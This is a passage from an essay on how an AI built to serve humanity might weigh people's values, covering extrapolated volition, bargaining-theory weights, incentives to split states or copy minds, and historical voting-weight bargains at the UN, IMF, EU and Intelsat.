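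Democracies can set rules of this kind too. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. The order applies only to government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to the public. They have much more freedom than under the Chinese rules, but many would rather build one model for both government and public customers.

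### What extrapolation can correct

An AI that could work out people's extrapolated volitions would not have to take their answers at face value. Lena's fear would no longer matter, as long as the police couldn't see what the AI learned about her. Marat would also be easy to help, because in Arbital's version of CEV the AI works out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, and it would know that the books are genuine.

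That condition is only as good as the AI's own knowledge. If a model had learned its history from scripted newspapers, a Marat who knew everything it knew might still think the books were forgeries. A superintelligent AI could presumably work out who wrote the articles and why, but we shouldn't assume that the models Waight and colleagues tested could.

Olga is the difficult case. Arbital's version also has people consider every argument and know themselves perfectly, so she would learn exactly how her school made her obedient. She might then reject what it taught her. Or she might point out that Swedish schools teach children to value free speech, and nobody thinks Swedes should stop valuing it because they were taught to.

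Philosophers call a similar problem adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster begins with the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. If we go by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing by going without grapes, but he holds those preferences only because he can't have any. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. A citizen who has stopped wanting a vote because she will never get one is more like the fox.

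Amartya Sen made the same point about poverty. He cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widowers often complained of poor health and widows hardly ever did. The widows had learned to expect less and were probably no healthier than the widowers, so a survey of their satisfaction would not have shown how badly off they were.

More facts might not be enough to change such preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader asks whether people would change a preference after examining it and living in better conditions. A woman who has never been able to refuse her husband may need to live for a while where she can before her preferences change, and reading about such a life may not have the same effect.

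Yudkowsky's original description of CEV partly allows for this, because it includes what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". But someone has to decide what that upbringing is like. Twenty years in Stockholm might make Olga a liberal, and twenty years in a close religious village might make a Swede more like Olga. If the AI imagines a new upbringing only for Olga, the developers have chosen the answer for her.

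The order and wording of what people learn could matter too. Olga might react differently to a dissident's memoir if she had first read about a civil war that followed a revolution. Arbital concedes that even a term like "know more" seems value-laden, and that a person's answer may vary with how an idea is explained. For a person with inconsistent tastes in pizza, it suggests falling back on something simpler, such as letting them pick their own toppings. For Olga, that would mean going back to the values her school gave her.

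The fallback is still reasonable for choices that affect only Olga. The AI could leave her alone and help Lena read the books. Olga would object, since she thinks Lena shouldn't read them either, and this compromise gives no weight to her view about other people. Martha Nussbaum would accept that result, because she thinks everyone should have certain basic capabilities whatever their current preferences. Writing a list of those capabilities into the AI would protect Lena more reliably than extrapolation, but whoever wrote the list would be deciding in advance what people ought to want, which Yudkowsky hoped to avoid.

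### How many people approve of a strong leader

Many people may share Olga's view. Forethought puts approval of a strong leader or military rule at 64% across 24 countries and 31% in the likely member countries of an AI project. These figures appear to come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which covers a 2023 survey of nearly 31,000 adults.

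Pew asked people whether various systems would be a good way to govern their own country, including military rule and rule by a strong leader who can make decisions "without interference from parliament or the courts". The share who approved of at least one of these two ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India.

Pew's summary figure is 31%, the median of all 24 countries, and Pew doesn't report the 64% figure. Forethought doesn't explain how it averaged the results, and its list of the 24 countries leaves out the United States and Australia. The 64% can't be a simple average of the countries, because half of them were at or below about 31% and none was above 85%, which puts the average under 60%.

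Weighting the countries by population would be consistent with the 64% figure. India has nearly half the people in the 22 countries, so it would supply about 40 of the 64 points, and the figure for the other 21 would be roughly 45%. Support for authoritarian rule therefore looks like a minority view if we summarise the survey by country and a majority view if we count people. Ghassim and Pauli found something similar in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, a survey of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. International majorities rejected a world government only if the question left its form unspecified and each country had equal weight.

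Respondents could approve of several systems, so the 64% doesn't mean that most people want to abolish elections. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports that majorities in every country also approved of representative democracy, with a median of 77%. More than a third of Indians must have approved of both. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it.

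We also learn little from the survey about people in the most repressive countries, because all 24 countries surveyed have at least some elements of representative democracy. China and Russia aren't among them. And respondents were thinking about their own governments, so we can't tell whether they would want an AI to support a strong leader in another country.

Still, these answers count against the idea that an AI will be liberal if it gives every person equal weight. Extrapolation might change many of the answers, and CEV's demand for broad agreement would make it hard for a bare majority to impose a strongman on everyone else. But someone who supports the person rule because it treats people as equals can't then leave out the 85% of Indians and 8% of Swedes who approve of authoritarian rule.

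## How splitting, merging and population growth change a party's share

A government that knows the weighting rule in advance can try to change the numbers the rule uses. It could split its country into several states, merge it with neighbours or increase its population. Bargaining theory, the study of how parties divide the gains from an agreement, helps identify which of these changes would benefit the government under each rule.

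### How weights become shares

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the possible agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is what the agreement would give it minus what it would get if there were no deal. The payoffs without a deal are called the disagreement point. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) builds on this procedure.

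(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × …

Here x is how much a party values its part of the agreement, and d is how much it values having no deal. If two people divide 100 coins and would otherwise get nothing, they get 50 each. If one of them would get 20 coins without a deal, that person gets 60 and the other gets 40, because (60 − 20) × 40 = 1,600 and no other division gives a larger product.

If we multiply the gains, we don't need to compare how much different people care. Measuring one person's gains in units a hundred times smaller would make every product a hundred times larger, so the same agreement would still have the largest product.

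The weighted form raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) treats Nash's original as the special case in which all weights are equal. When parties divide a fixed amount and would get nothing without a deal, each party's share is its weight divided by the total weight.

Governments might bargain like this over an AI treaty, and the disagreement point would then be what would happen without a treaty. If an AI instead used the formula to combine people's values without any talks, its developers would have to choose the disagreement point.

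### Two bargainers who act as one

Suppose three people with equal weights divide something, so each gets a third. If two of them bargain as a single party, each of the two parties gets half. The pair now share a half instead of two-thirds, and the third person gains what they lost. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox, after the game theorist John Harsanyi.

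*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) explains the paradox by the right to make proposals. Two people who bargain separately each have this right, but they share a single right if they merge.

Counting states equally also reduces the share that people in large countries get. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, study a solution that gives each of p groups a share of 1/p, so each member of a group of c people gets 1/(p × c). With three countries of 100 million, 40 million and 30 million people, the people of the largest would together get 59% if everyone bargained separately, but only 33% if the three countries bargained as equals.

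Bergantiños and colleagues show that several other ways of extending bargaining theory to groups lead to the same solution. This doesn't independently support the equal-state rule, because they derive the solution partly by assuming coalitional symmetry, which requires that when groups divide a fixed amount, each group gets the same total whatever its size. Nash's original solution, with persons as the parties, satisfies all their other assumptions, so the choice of states over persons depends on assuming coalitional symmetry.

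The paradox can disappear when a group can threaten to leave the others out and still gain from working together. Vidal-Puga discusses an example in which two people can each make 1 unit alone, a third can make about 2.7, and all three together can make about 5.2. Bargaining jointly lowers the pair's expected payoff from 1.135 to 1.125 each if they can make only 2 units without the third person, but raises it from 1.22 to 1.25 each if they can make 2.5. Two states that could build a powerful AI together but not separately might likewise gain by negotiating as one.

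Vidal-Puga also changes the procedure so that a group's chance of making the final proposal is proportional to its size. The pair then gain from bargaining jointly in both versions of the example. In the less favourable version, each receives 1.167 instead of 1.125.

### Where the exponent comes from

*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions for bargaining between groups from consistency and a few other conditions. In bargaining theory, consistency usually means that if some parties took their agreed shares and left, the others would divide the rest as before. In these solutions, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant exponent, which can be zero or any positive number. For states, these are the weights w = n^a.

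The axioms don't determine the exponent a, though, and the joint-bargaining paradox depends on it. When two of three equal bargainers merge, their combined share goes from 67% to 2^a / (2^a + 1), which is 50% for a = 0, 59% for a = 1/2 and 67% for a = 1. With a = 2 they would get 80%, so states would have a strong reason to merge or to conquer one another.

Unequal weights can also come from counting copies. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proves that dropping Nash's requirement of symmetry between two parties leads to exactly the solutions obtained by replicating the parties and treating all the copies equally. Suppose two identical copies of Anna bargain with one Ben. If each Anna gains x and Ben gains y, the product of the three gains is x × x × y, or x²y, which is the product that the weighted solution maximizes when the weights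 are 2 and 1.

The population-scaled rule with bloc positions more or less treats China as 1.41 billion identical people who all want what the state says they want. The person rule has just as many bargainers, but they can disagree.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) offers a reason to prefer a = 1. It is about agents in distant parts of the universe who cooperate without communicating and don't know exactly who the others are. It weights each type of agent by its probability, so relabelling one type as two identical types with the same combined probability doesn't change the result. If we require the same for states, redrawing a border between people who want the same things should change nothing. Among weights of the form n^a, only a = 1 meets this requirement. The paper adds that other ideas of fairness might favour other weights, and a defender of small peoples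 would presumably agree.

### Size and ratification

In treaty talks, size may matter less than these formulas imply. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that divide a fixed surplus, where each group's members must ratify the deal. They find that a group's total share doesn't depend on how many members it has, but rises with the size of the majority needed to ratify.

The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* uses a treaty between the United States and Canada to show how a group's approval rule affects the deal it is offered. If a simple majority of senators could approve the treaty, Canada could offer a deal that was good for only 26 of the 50 states. With a two-thirds requirement, it has to satisfy 34. Delegating the talks to a committee has the opposite effect, because members who are left out expect little and so will accept a worse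 deal.

A 1944 treaty shows both effects. The United States gave Mexico more water from the Colorado River, which mostly supplied California's farmers, in return for Rio Grande water that only Texas could use. A Texas senator chaired the committee that handled much of the negotiation. But 64 of the 96 senators had to approve the treaty, which limited how far Mexico could favour some states over others.

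In an earlier version of the model, Sethi and Yoo (2020) concluded that smaller groups extract more, which gives dictatorships an innate advantage over democracies. The later result removes the effect of size, but a dictator may still have the advantage because ratification in a group of one requires everyone's agreement, so the other side can't win over a bare majority and ignore the rest. A democracy could match this only by requiring unanimity, though the supermajority rules that Sethi and Yoo recommended in the earlier version would make up part of the difference.

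Either way, the advantage goes to the dictator rather than his people, who have no part in ratifying the deal or dividing the gains. The model also concerns signatories, and their bargaining strength need not determine whose values count.

### Splitting and merging states

Suppose a state with n people splits into k equal parts. Each part has n/k people and a weight of (n/k)^a, so together they have

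k × (n/k)^a = k^(1 − a) × n^a

If a state's weight is proportional to its population raised to the power a, splitting it into k equal states multiplies the total weight by k^(1 − a). A split into four equal states quadruples the total weight under the equal-state rule (a = 0), doubles it under the square-root rule (a = 1/2), and leaves it unchanged under the population-scaled rule (a = 1). Merging four equal states has the reverse effect.

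The table shows what this would do to shares if nobody else changed anything. The American states are assumed to be equal in size, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Arrangement | Share, a = 0 | Share, a = 1/2 | Share, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States as one state | 0.52% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| United States as 50 states | 20.7% | 14% | 4.2% |
| EU members as 27 states | 14.0% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
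| EU merged into one state | 0.60% | 2.8% | 5.4% |

The equal-state rule would sharply reduce Europeans' combined share if they completed their union and became one country. If the United States split into separate countries, Americans' combined share would grow, even if Washington still made every decision.

Parts of a country may want to leave without waiting for the government to divide it. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study a group whose members can stay or bargain alone. Suppose three groups divide something equally and one of them has five members, who get 1/15 each. A member who leaves becomes a fourth party and gets 1/4. If all five leave, there are seven parties and each gets 1/7, still more than 1/15. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that people who switch one at a time, whenever it benefits them, always end up in an arrangement that nobody wants to leave.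 In this example, the only such arrangement is the one in which all five bargain alone. If every person on Earth could become a state of one, the equal-state rule would turn into the person rule.

Real secession is expensive and often violent, and other states have to recognise the result. A new UN member needs a recommendation from the Security Council and a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. But a large state with enough leverage can get extra seats without breaking up, as the Soviet Union did in 1945.

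According to the FDR Library, the plans for the UN already included "one nation, one vote" in the General Assembly, and one of Franklin Roosevelt's main goals at the Yalta conference was to bring the Soviet Union into the organisation. Stalin asked for 16 additional votes, one for each Soviet republic. Roosevelt replied that he would then want a vote for each of the 48 American states, and Stalin settled for three. Time's *The Tangled Web* reported this account of the exchange, which Roosevelt gave privately to members of Congress to justify the deal.

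When the agreement became public at the end of March 1945, people objected to the extra votes and even more strongly to the secrecy. The United States announced that it wouldn't ask for extra votes for itself, but it still supported seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia (now Belarus). Moscow therefore controlled three of the UN's 51 original seats, or 5.9%, compared with the 2.0% it would have had with a single seat.

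Ukraine kept its UN seat when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The seat had once given Moscow an extra vote, but by 2022, when the General Assembly held an emergency session on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it belonged to a country at war with Moscow. Ukraine could vote against Moscow because each member votes afresh on each question. If the UN's founders had instead built an AI that permanently pursued the values each member reported in 1945, Ukraine's share would still go toward the values reported under Stalin.

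### Population growth and digital people

The population-scaled rule removes the reward for splitting but rewards population growth. If a state's population grows by a factor of g, its weight grows by a factor of g^a. A state whose population quadruples therefore keeps the same weight under the equal-state rule, doubles its weight under the square-root rule and quadruples it under the population-scaled rule.

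| Exponent | Weight after splitting into four | Weight after fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 4 times | Unchanged |
| a = 1/2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| a = 1 | Unchanged | 4 times |

The two factors in each row multiply to four, and they would for any other value of a. No exponent can remove both incentives.

Ordinary births hardly change a party's share for decades. Even a population growing at a fast 2% a year takes 35 years to double. Governments could raise their numbers more quickly by attracting migrants or inflating census counts. In the 1960s, Nigeria's regions bitterly disputed census results because seats in parliament depended on them.

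Forethought worries that populations could grow much faster after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Robots might raise children grown in artificial wombs. There might also be digital people, minds that run on computers, whom anyone with enough hardware could copy. Forethought argues that if such people had equal votes, whichever country grew fastest could seize power.

A country of 10 million people could become a majority of the world's population in ten doublings, which would give it 10.2 billion people to the rest of the world's 8.2 billion. If it could double its population every month, this would take ten months.

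The person rule has the same weakness, and an individual could exploit it. Kalai uses copies as a mathematical device, but a rich person who could run nine billion copies of himself would outweigh everyone else alive. A government that chose which minds to copy could also gain a great deal.

One answer is to have copies share the original's weight, similar to the probability weights described above, so that nobody gains anything by copying. But two copies that have lived apart for fifty years might disagree about nearly everything, and it would be hard to justify counting each of them as half a person.

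### Fixed weights and closed registers

Forethought proposes fixing each country's voting weight when the project begins. Later population growth would not change a country's weight, and a split would not change the total if the new states had to divide the old one's weight. Forethought acknowledges that weights initially proportional to population could become very disproportionate.

Suppose China's population halves and Nigeria's doubles, which is roughly what UN demographers project for this century. If each country's weight stayed fixed in proportion to its population today, each person in China would have four times the weight of each person in Nigeria. Digital people could make the gap far wider. If one country's population grew a thousandfold by admitting them, each resident's weight would fall to a thousandth of what it was.

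Forethought also recommends making the whole arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years. This would limit the disproportion if the renegotiation worked. But the countries with too much weight by then would have the most votes and the least reason to give them up.

A rule that counts persons could instead use a register of everyone alive on a set date, each with equal weight. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is already close to this, since it extrapolates the volition of the people who exist when it runs. Once the register closes, having children, copying minds or redrawing borders would not increase a party's share. If the date is announced in advance, states have a reason to inflate their numbers before it, so a date in the past would be safer. Inventing citizens wouldn't help a state if the AI had to extrapolate each person's volition,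 because invented citizens have none.

A closed register excludes future people more completely than fixed state weights do. A child born in Nigeria the year after the register closed would have no weight on it, but would share in Nigeria's fixed weight, at least if the state divided that weight among its people's views. At about 130 million births a year, the register would omit close to four billion people after thirty years.

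A commenter on the Arbital page imagines a woman called Evelyn, who has many children and thinks that future generations should have weight too. The reply, as with animals and the dead, is that people on the register could choose to provide for those generations. This is plausible for grandchildren but less so for digital people, whom many people on the register might see as property or a threat.

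The register does have one clear advantage. Nobody can take over a person's fixed weight, whereas a state's fixed weight passes to whoever later governs the state, including a junta.

The drafters could also leave the register open to children but closed to copies. This would remove the incentive to copy but keep some incentive to have large families. Copying might change a party's share within months, while having large families would change it slowly. The drafters would still have to decide what to do about artificial wombs, and about digital people who are not copies of anyone.

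### A lottery as the disagreement point

A Nash bargain depends on the disagreement point as well as the weights, and a badly chosen disagreement point can make equal weights nearly worthless. One option that looks fair is a lottery in which, if the parties can't agree, the AI picks one of them at random and does whatever that party wants. Each party has the same chance of being picked and a reason to compromise to avoid the lottery.

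The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this lottery as the fallback in his "parliamentary model", in which delegates for rival ethical theories bargain over what to do. CEV's supporters had cited the model to explain how a minority with strong preferences could protect what it cares about. Thomas Cederborg, the critic of CEV, saw that the lottery gives enormous power to anyone who wants to do great harm.

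Yudkowsky's note on Arbital about the 1% who want to create a hell for everyone else assumes that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Give an ordinary person's life in heaven a value of 1, in hell a value of −100, and an outcome in which they get nothing a value of 0. Even if every other winner of the lottery would create heaven for all, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

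That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would rather give up all the world's resources in return for a promise of no hell than let the lottery go ahead.

How much they would have to hand over also depends on how much the 1% value creating hell. Suppose the 1% value it 50 times as much as having all the resources for other purposes. A 1% chance of hell is then worth half the resources to them, so they will refuse any smaller offer, and Nash's formula gives them barely more than half. If they value hell 100 times as much as the resources, they will refuse anything less than everything.

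Yudkowsky adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly himself included, isn't reliable enough to implement CEV.

If the lottery is among states, the danger depends on who controls a state and how much weight that state has. The table shows each party's chance of winning. It also shows how bad the threatened harm must be, as a multiple of how good heaven is, before everyone else would concede everything.

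| Party that threatens harm | Lottery | Chance of winning | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | Among persons | 1 in 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion times |
| 1% of humanity | Among persons | 1% | 99 times |
| One government | Among states, equal chances | 0.52% | 192 times |
| A government with the United States' weight | Among states, by population | 4.2% | 23 times |
| A government with China's weight | Among states, by population | 17.1% | 5 times |

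In a lottery among persons, a threat of Cederborg's kind needs 83 million people who share a monstrous wish. If the lottery is among states with equal chances, two like-minded governments together have slightly more than a 1% chance of winning. If chances are scaled by population, the government of a very large country could extort the rest by threatening something much less bad than hell. A future that most people would consider five times as bad as heaven is good might involve only religious persecution or permanent surveillance, which some governments already practise.

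A lottery among states protects people from a cruel minority scattered across the world. If the minority is 1% of people, spread evenly across states, and each state takes its majority's position, the minority has no chance of winning. It would have a 1% chance if the AI picked a state at random and then picked one of that state's people at random.

The threat in Cederborg's example is sincere, but it doesn't have to be if the AI relies on governments' declared positions. A government could declare a monstrous wish it doesn't have and still get the concessions.

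The obvious fix is a disagreement point at which no party can harm another. The AI could do nothing if the parties fail to agree, although that favours those who are content with the world as it is. Or it could give each party an equal share of the available resources and stop them from using it against the others. If the parties are persons, this would prevent anyone who wants to create a hell from putting other people in it. If they are states, it would protect each country from the others, but a government could still use its share to create a hell for its own citizens.

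## What weighting rules powerful states have accepted before

Governments have argued about voting weights in nearly every institution they have built together. O'Neill and Peleg's *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) describes a recurring pattern in which rich states ask for more votes because they pay more, and poor states reply that all states are sovereign equals. States less often ask for votes by population. These bargains settled how governments vote, not whose values an AI counts, but they are some of the best evidence of what powerful states will agree to.

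### A Senate for states and a House for people

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, each state had one vote in Congress. At the 1787 Philadelphia convention that drafted a replacement, Virginia, the most populous state, proposed two chambers, with votes in both based on free population or tax contributions. New Jersey proposed keeping a single chamber with one vote per state. Delaware's delegates had instructions not to give up the state's equal vote, and one of them, Gunning Bedford, warned that the small states might look for a foreign ally.

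On 16 July the convention settled on equal votes in the Senate and seats by population in the House of Representatives, counting three-fifths of enslaved people. Five states voted for the compromise and four against, while Massachusetts was divided. Each state had one vote at the convention, which probably decided the result. In the 1790 census the five states in favour had about 1.2 million people, and the four against had more than 1.5 million.

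The large states got a national government that could tax people directly, but they could not run it alone, because a law must pass both chambers. The small states also got a guarantee that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Virginia then had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, and California now has about 67 times as many as Wyoming, but each state still has two senators.

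In the Electoral College, which chooses the president, each state has as many votes as it has seats in the House and Senate combined. In an example from Kurz and colleagues, California had 11.9% of the population and 10.2% of the votes, while Wyoming had 0.2% of the population and 0.6% of the votes.

### One vote each, and five vetoes

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly's decisions are generally non-binding, as Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) points out. Since 2022 the Assembly has repeatedly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and called for Russian troops to leave, but they remain there.

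The Security Council can order sanctions or military action, and the Charter obliges every UN member to carry out its decisions. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom can each veto any resolution that isn't procedural. Russia used its veto the day after it invaded Ukraine.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on the veto before the other founding members met in San Francisco in 1945. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led an unsuccessful attempt to narrow it. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the smaller countries that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up his copy as he spoke.

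The Assembly does bind its members on one important subject, their payments to the UN budget. It sets each country's share, and Tuvalu's vote on this counts as much as the United States'. In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut American payments from 25% of the budget to 20% unless the UN weighted budget votes by contribution. The UN kept equal votes but agreed the next year to seek consensus on the budget, which gave the largest contributors something close to a veto.

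The United States can also protect itself by refusing to pay. It paid nothing toward the UN's regular budget in 2025, and its debt rose to nearly $2.2 billion, according to Better World Campaign's *UN Explained Budget*.

### Votes for money at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, gives members votes mainly according to their quotas, the money they commit to it. In 1944 its founders presented the quotas as the result of a formula, but the formula was written to produce quotas already chosen for the most important members. *The Governance* (2024) quotes Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who wrote it, on what his superior, Harry Dexter White, asked for. The formula was to be based on gold and dollar holdings, national income and trade, and it had to give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain about half of that, the Soviet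 Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again.

The reason was the war. The economist Ousmène Jacques Mandeng quotes minutes of the American delegation's discussions in which a delegate says that giving China more than India would be foolish on trade grounds, but that China had to be kept happy to beat Japan.

The IMF's rules also make a small concession to equality by dividing 5.502% of the votes, called "basic votes", evenly among members, whatever their quotas. In 2012 this helped give Tuvalu 0.03% of the total, according to the IMF, which per person was more than fifty times the American figure. The quota formula that the IMF described in 2016 does not count population directly. It gives GDP a weight of 50%, openness to the world economy 30%, economic variability 15% and reserves 5%. China has about 6% of the votes and 17% of the world's people.

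Major decisions at the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.49%, so it can block them alone, as the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) explains. The threshold was originally 80%, but members raised it in the 1970s, when the American share was falling towards 20%. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14%, just too little to block such decisions.

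A country can also lose voting weight but gain voting power, measured by how often its vote would change the result. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites an analysis of the 1970s amendment in which this happened to 38 countries. A high threshold gives small groups of countries more chances to block decisions, which makes it harder for every country, including the United States, to pass the ones it wants.

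The United States has been willing to give China a larger share of IMF votes when other countries gave up most of that share. A reform agreed in 2010 raised the shares of China, Brazil and India, mainly by reducing those of European countries, though Congress did not approve it until December 2015. In 2019 the United States blocked a further redistribution that most members supported, according to Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019).

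GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* (2023) reported that applying the 2010 formula again would raise China's vote share by over 7 percentage points and lower the United States' by about 2.5, leaving it with roughly 14% and no veto. The members instead agreed to raise all quotas by half and keep the shares unchanged. Even this has stalled in Congress, where some Republicans object to a promise to revise the quotas later, as the Reuters reporters Lawder and Shalal explain. In October 2026 the Treasury was still seeking approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

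### States and people in the EU Council

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the member states adopt laws that bind all of them. When the six founders began in 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Most majority decisions needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries each had an even number of votes, so their votes in favor could never add up to exactly 11, and Luxembourg's single vote, 6% of the total, could never change the result in these decisions.

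As the European Union grew, its members bargained over new weights, which ended up close to the square-root rule although nobody had derived them from it. Kurz and colleagues found that the weights used before the last reform were roughly proportional to population raised to the power 0.47. Germany had 16.3% of the people but 8.4% of the votes. France had insisted on as many votes as Germany, although it had over 20 million fewer people.

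Germany gained most when the EU switched to double-majority voting. A law now needs the support of at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has nearly 19% of that population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so that the three largest cannot block laws by themselves.

Poland fought this change hardest. Under the old weights, it had 27 votes to Germany's 29, despite having less than half Germany's population. Weighting by population would give Germany more than twice Poland's weight, so in 2007 Poland's government demanded weights based on the square root of population, which would have held the ratio to about 1.5. Its prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, argued that Poland would have had 66 million people if not for the Second World War. Poland did not get square-root weights, but it did secure a delay. The double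 majority applied from 2014, and until 2017 any member could ask for a vote under the old weights.

Both tests treat a state as a bloc, since a German minister's vote counts for the whole German population, including everyone who voted for the opposition. The European Parliament, which shares in making most EU laws, lets members from the same country vote differently. But Institut für Europäische Politik's *Electoral equality and EU-wide lists* (2021) notes that larger countries have fewer seats per inhabitant there. Governments also kept the veto for matters they considered most sensitive, including foreign policy and most taxes.

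### How the American share of Intelsat fell

Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment shares, which depended on how much each expected to use the system. Negotiators estimated use from long-distance telephone traffic and included American calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives that share as 60.1%. The correct figure is probably 61%, because only the higher figure fits the guaranteed American minimum of 50.5% that the paper also reports. New members could together take at most 17% of the votes, which would reduce a 61% share to 50.6%.

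The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed another 12.5% of the votes to pass fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If 60 days passed without agreement on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and those three countries' votes were enough. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

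The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. An American company, Comsat, had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the agreement existed. The United States still wanted partners, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and it wanted them quickly. The other countries signed fast on American terms in return for a promise to renegotiate.

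The United States kept the promise. Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, it could have no more than 40% of the votes however much it used the system, and Comsat's role as manager ended after a transition period. The agreements also set up an assembly in which each country had one vote, though weighted votes still decided how the system was run. By the 1980s other countries' traffic had grown so much that the American share was about a quarter.

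This is the clearest case here of a dominant state agreeing to reduce its own voting weight, but it had already got much of what it wanted. The network covered the globe in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Equal votes for states seem to survive where an institution's decisions are mostly non-binding or where its strongest members can block them. Institutions with more power over their members usually take account of population, money or both. The General Assembly fits the first pattern and the IMF fits the second. The US Senate fits only because the House checks it. Without the House, states would have equal votes on binding decisions that the largest of them, such as Virginia at the founding, could not block.

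The World Trade Organization (WTO) is harder to fit into this pattern. Its rules bind its members and each state formally has one vote, but it decides by consensus, so any member present can block a decision. Powerful states therefore have the veto that the pattern predicts, but weaker states have it too. In 2014 India used this power to hold up an agreement on customs procedures that nearly all other members wanted.

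The members were formally equal but had unequal bargaining power. When the WTO replaced an earlier trade agreement in 1995, the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old one, so countries that refused the new package would have lost their guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

WTO disputes are a partial exception, because a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States accepted this rule in 1995 and lost many cases under it. After about two decades, it used its veto over the appointment of appeal judges to escape such rulings, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear an appeal.

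The best counterexample is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. The original text also required the majority to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which fits the pattern. But a 1990 amendment replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, each with one vote per state. The United States accepted that it could lose such a vote. In practice, though, members look for consensus, the subject is narrow, and a country that objects can leave the treaty.

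No binding worldwide body has weighted votes by population alone, so no powerful state has accepted that rule at the world level. The US House and the EU Council both use population, but laws in both systems must also pass a test that counts states equally. The members were also neighbours with much in common. At the world level, unequal votes have usually been based on money. China and India would have gained most from population weights, but when the UN and the IMF were founded, China was fighting for survival and India was under British rule.

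### Formulas that states have not adopted

The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg wanted to make some Assembly decisions binding and thought that this required unequal votes. In *Revitalizing the United Nations* (2004), Schwartzberg proposes that a country's weight be the average of three percentages:

weight = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the country's share of the population of all UN members, C is its share of contributions to the UN budget, and M is its share of the membership, which is now 1/193, or 0.52%, for every member. The table uses the contributions for 2025 to 2027 from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) and population figures from Worldometer.

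| State | P | C | M | Weight | Weight per person (American = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 22.0% | 0.52% | 8.9% | 1 |
| China | 17.1% | 20.0% | 0.52% | 12.5% | 0.35 |
| India | 17.9% | 1.1% | 0.52% | 6.5% | 0.17 |
| Tuvalu | 0.00011% | 0.001% | 0.52% | 0.17% | 720 |

An American would count about six times as much as an Indian because the United States is richer. That may be reasonable for a body that spends its members' money, but it is hard to defend as a way to decide whose values an AI follows.

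In 2004 the United States had the largest weight, at 9.1%, and China had 7.7%. China has since overtaken it because China's contribution has grown. If the formula counted money paid rather than owed, the American weight for 2025 would have been 1.6%. A later version avoids this problem by using shares of world GDP instead of contributions. *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly* calculates that this version would give China 12.0%, the United States 8.3% and India 7.9%.

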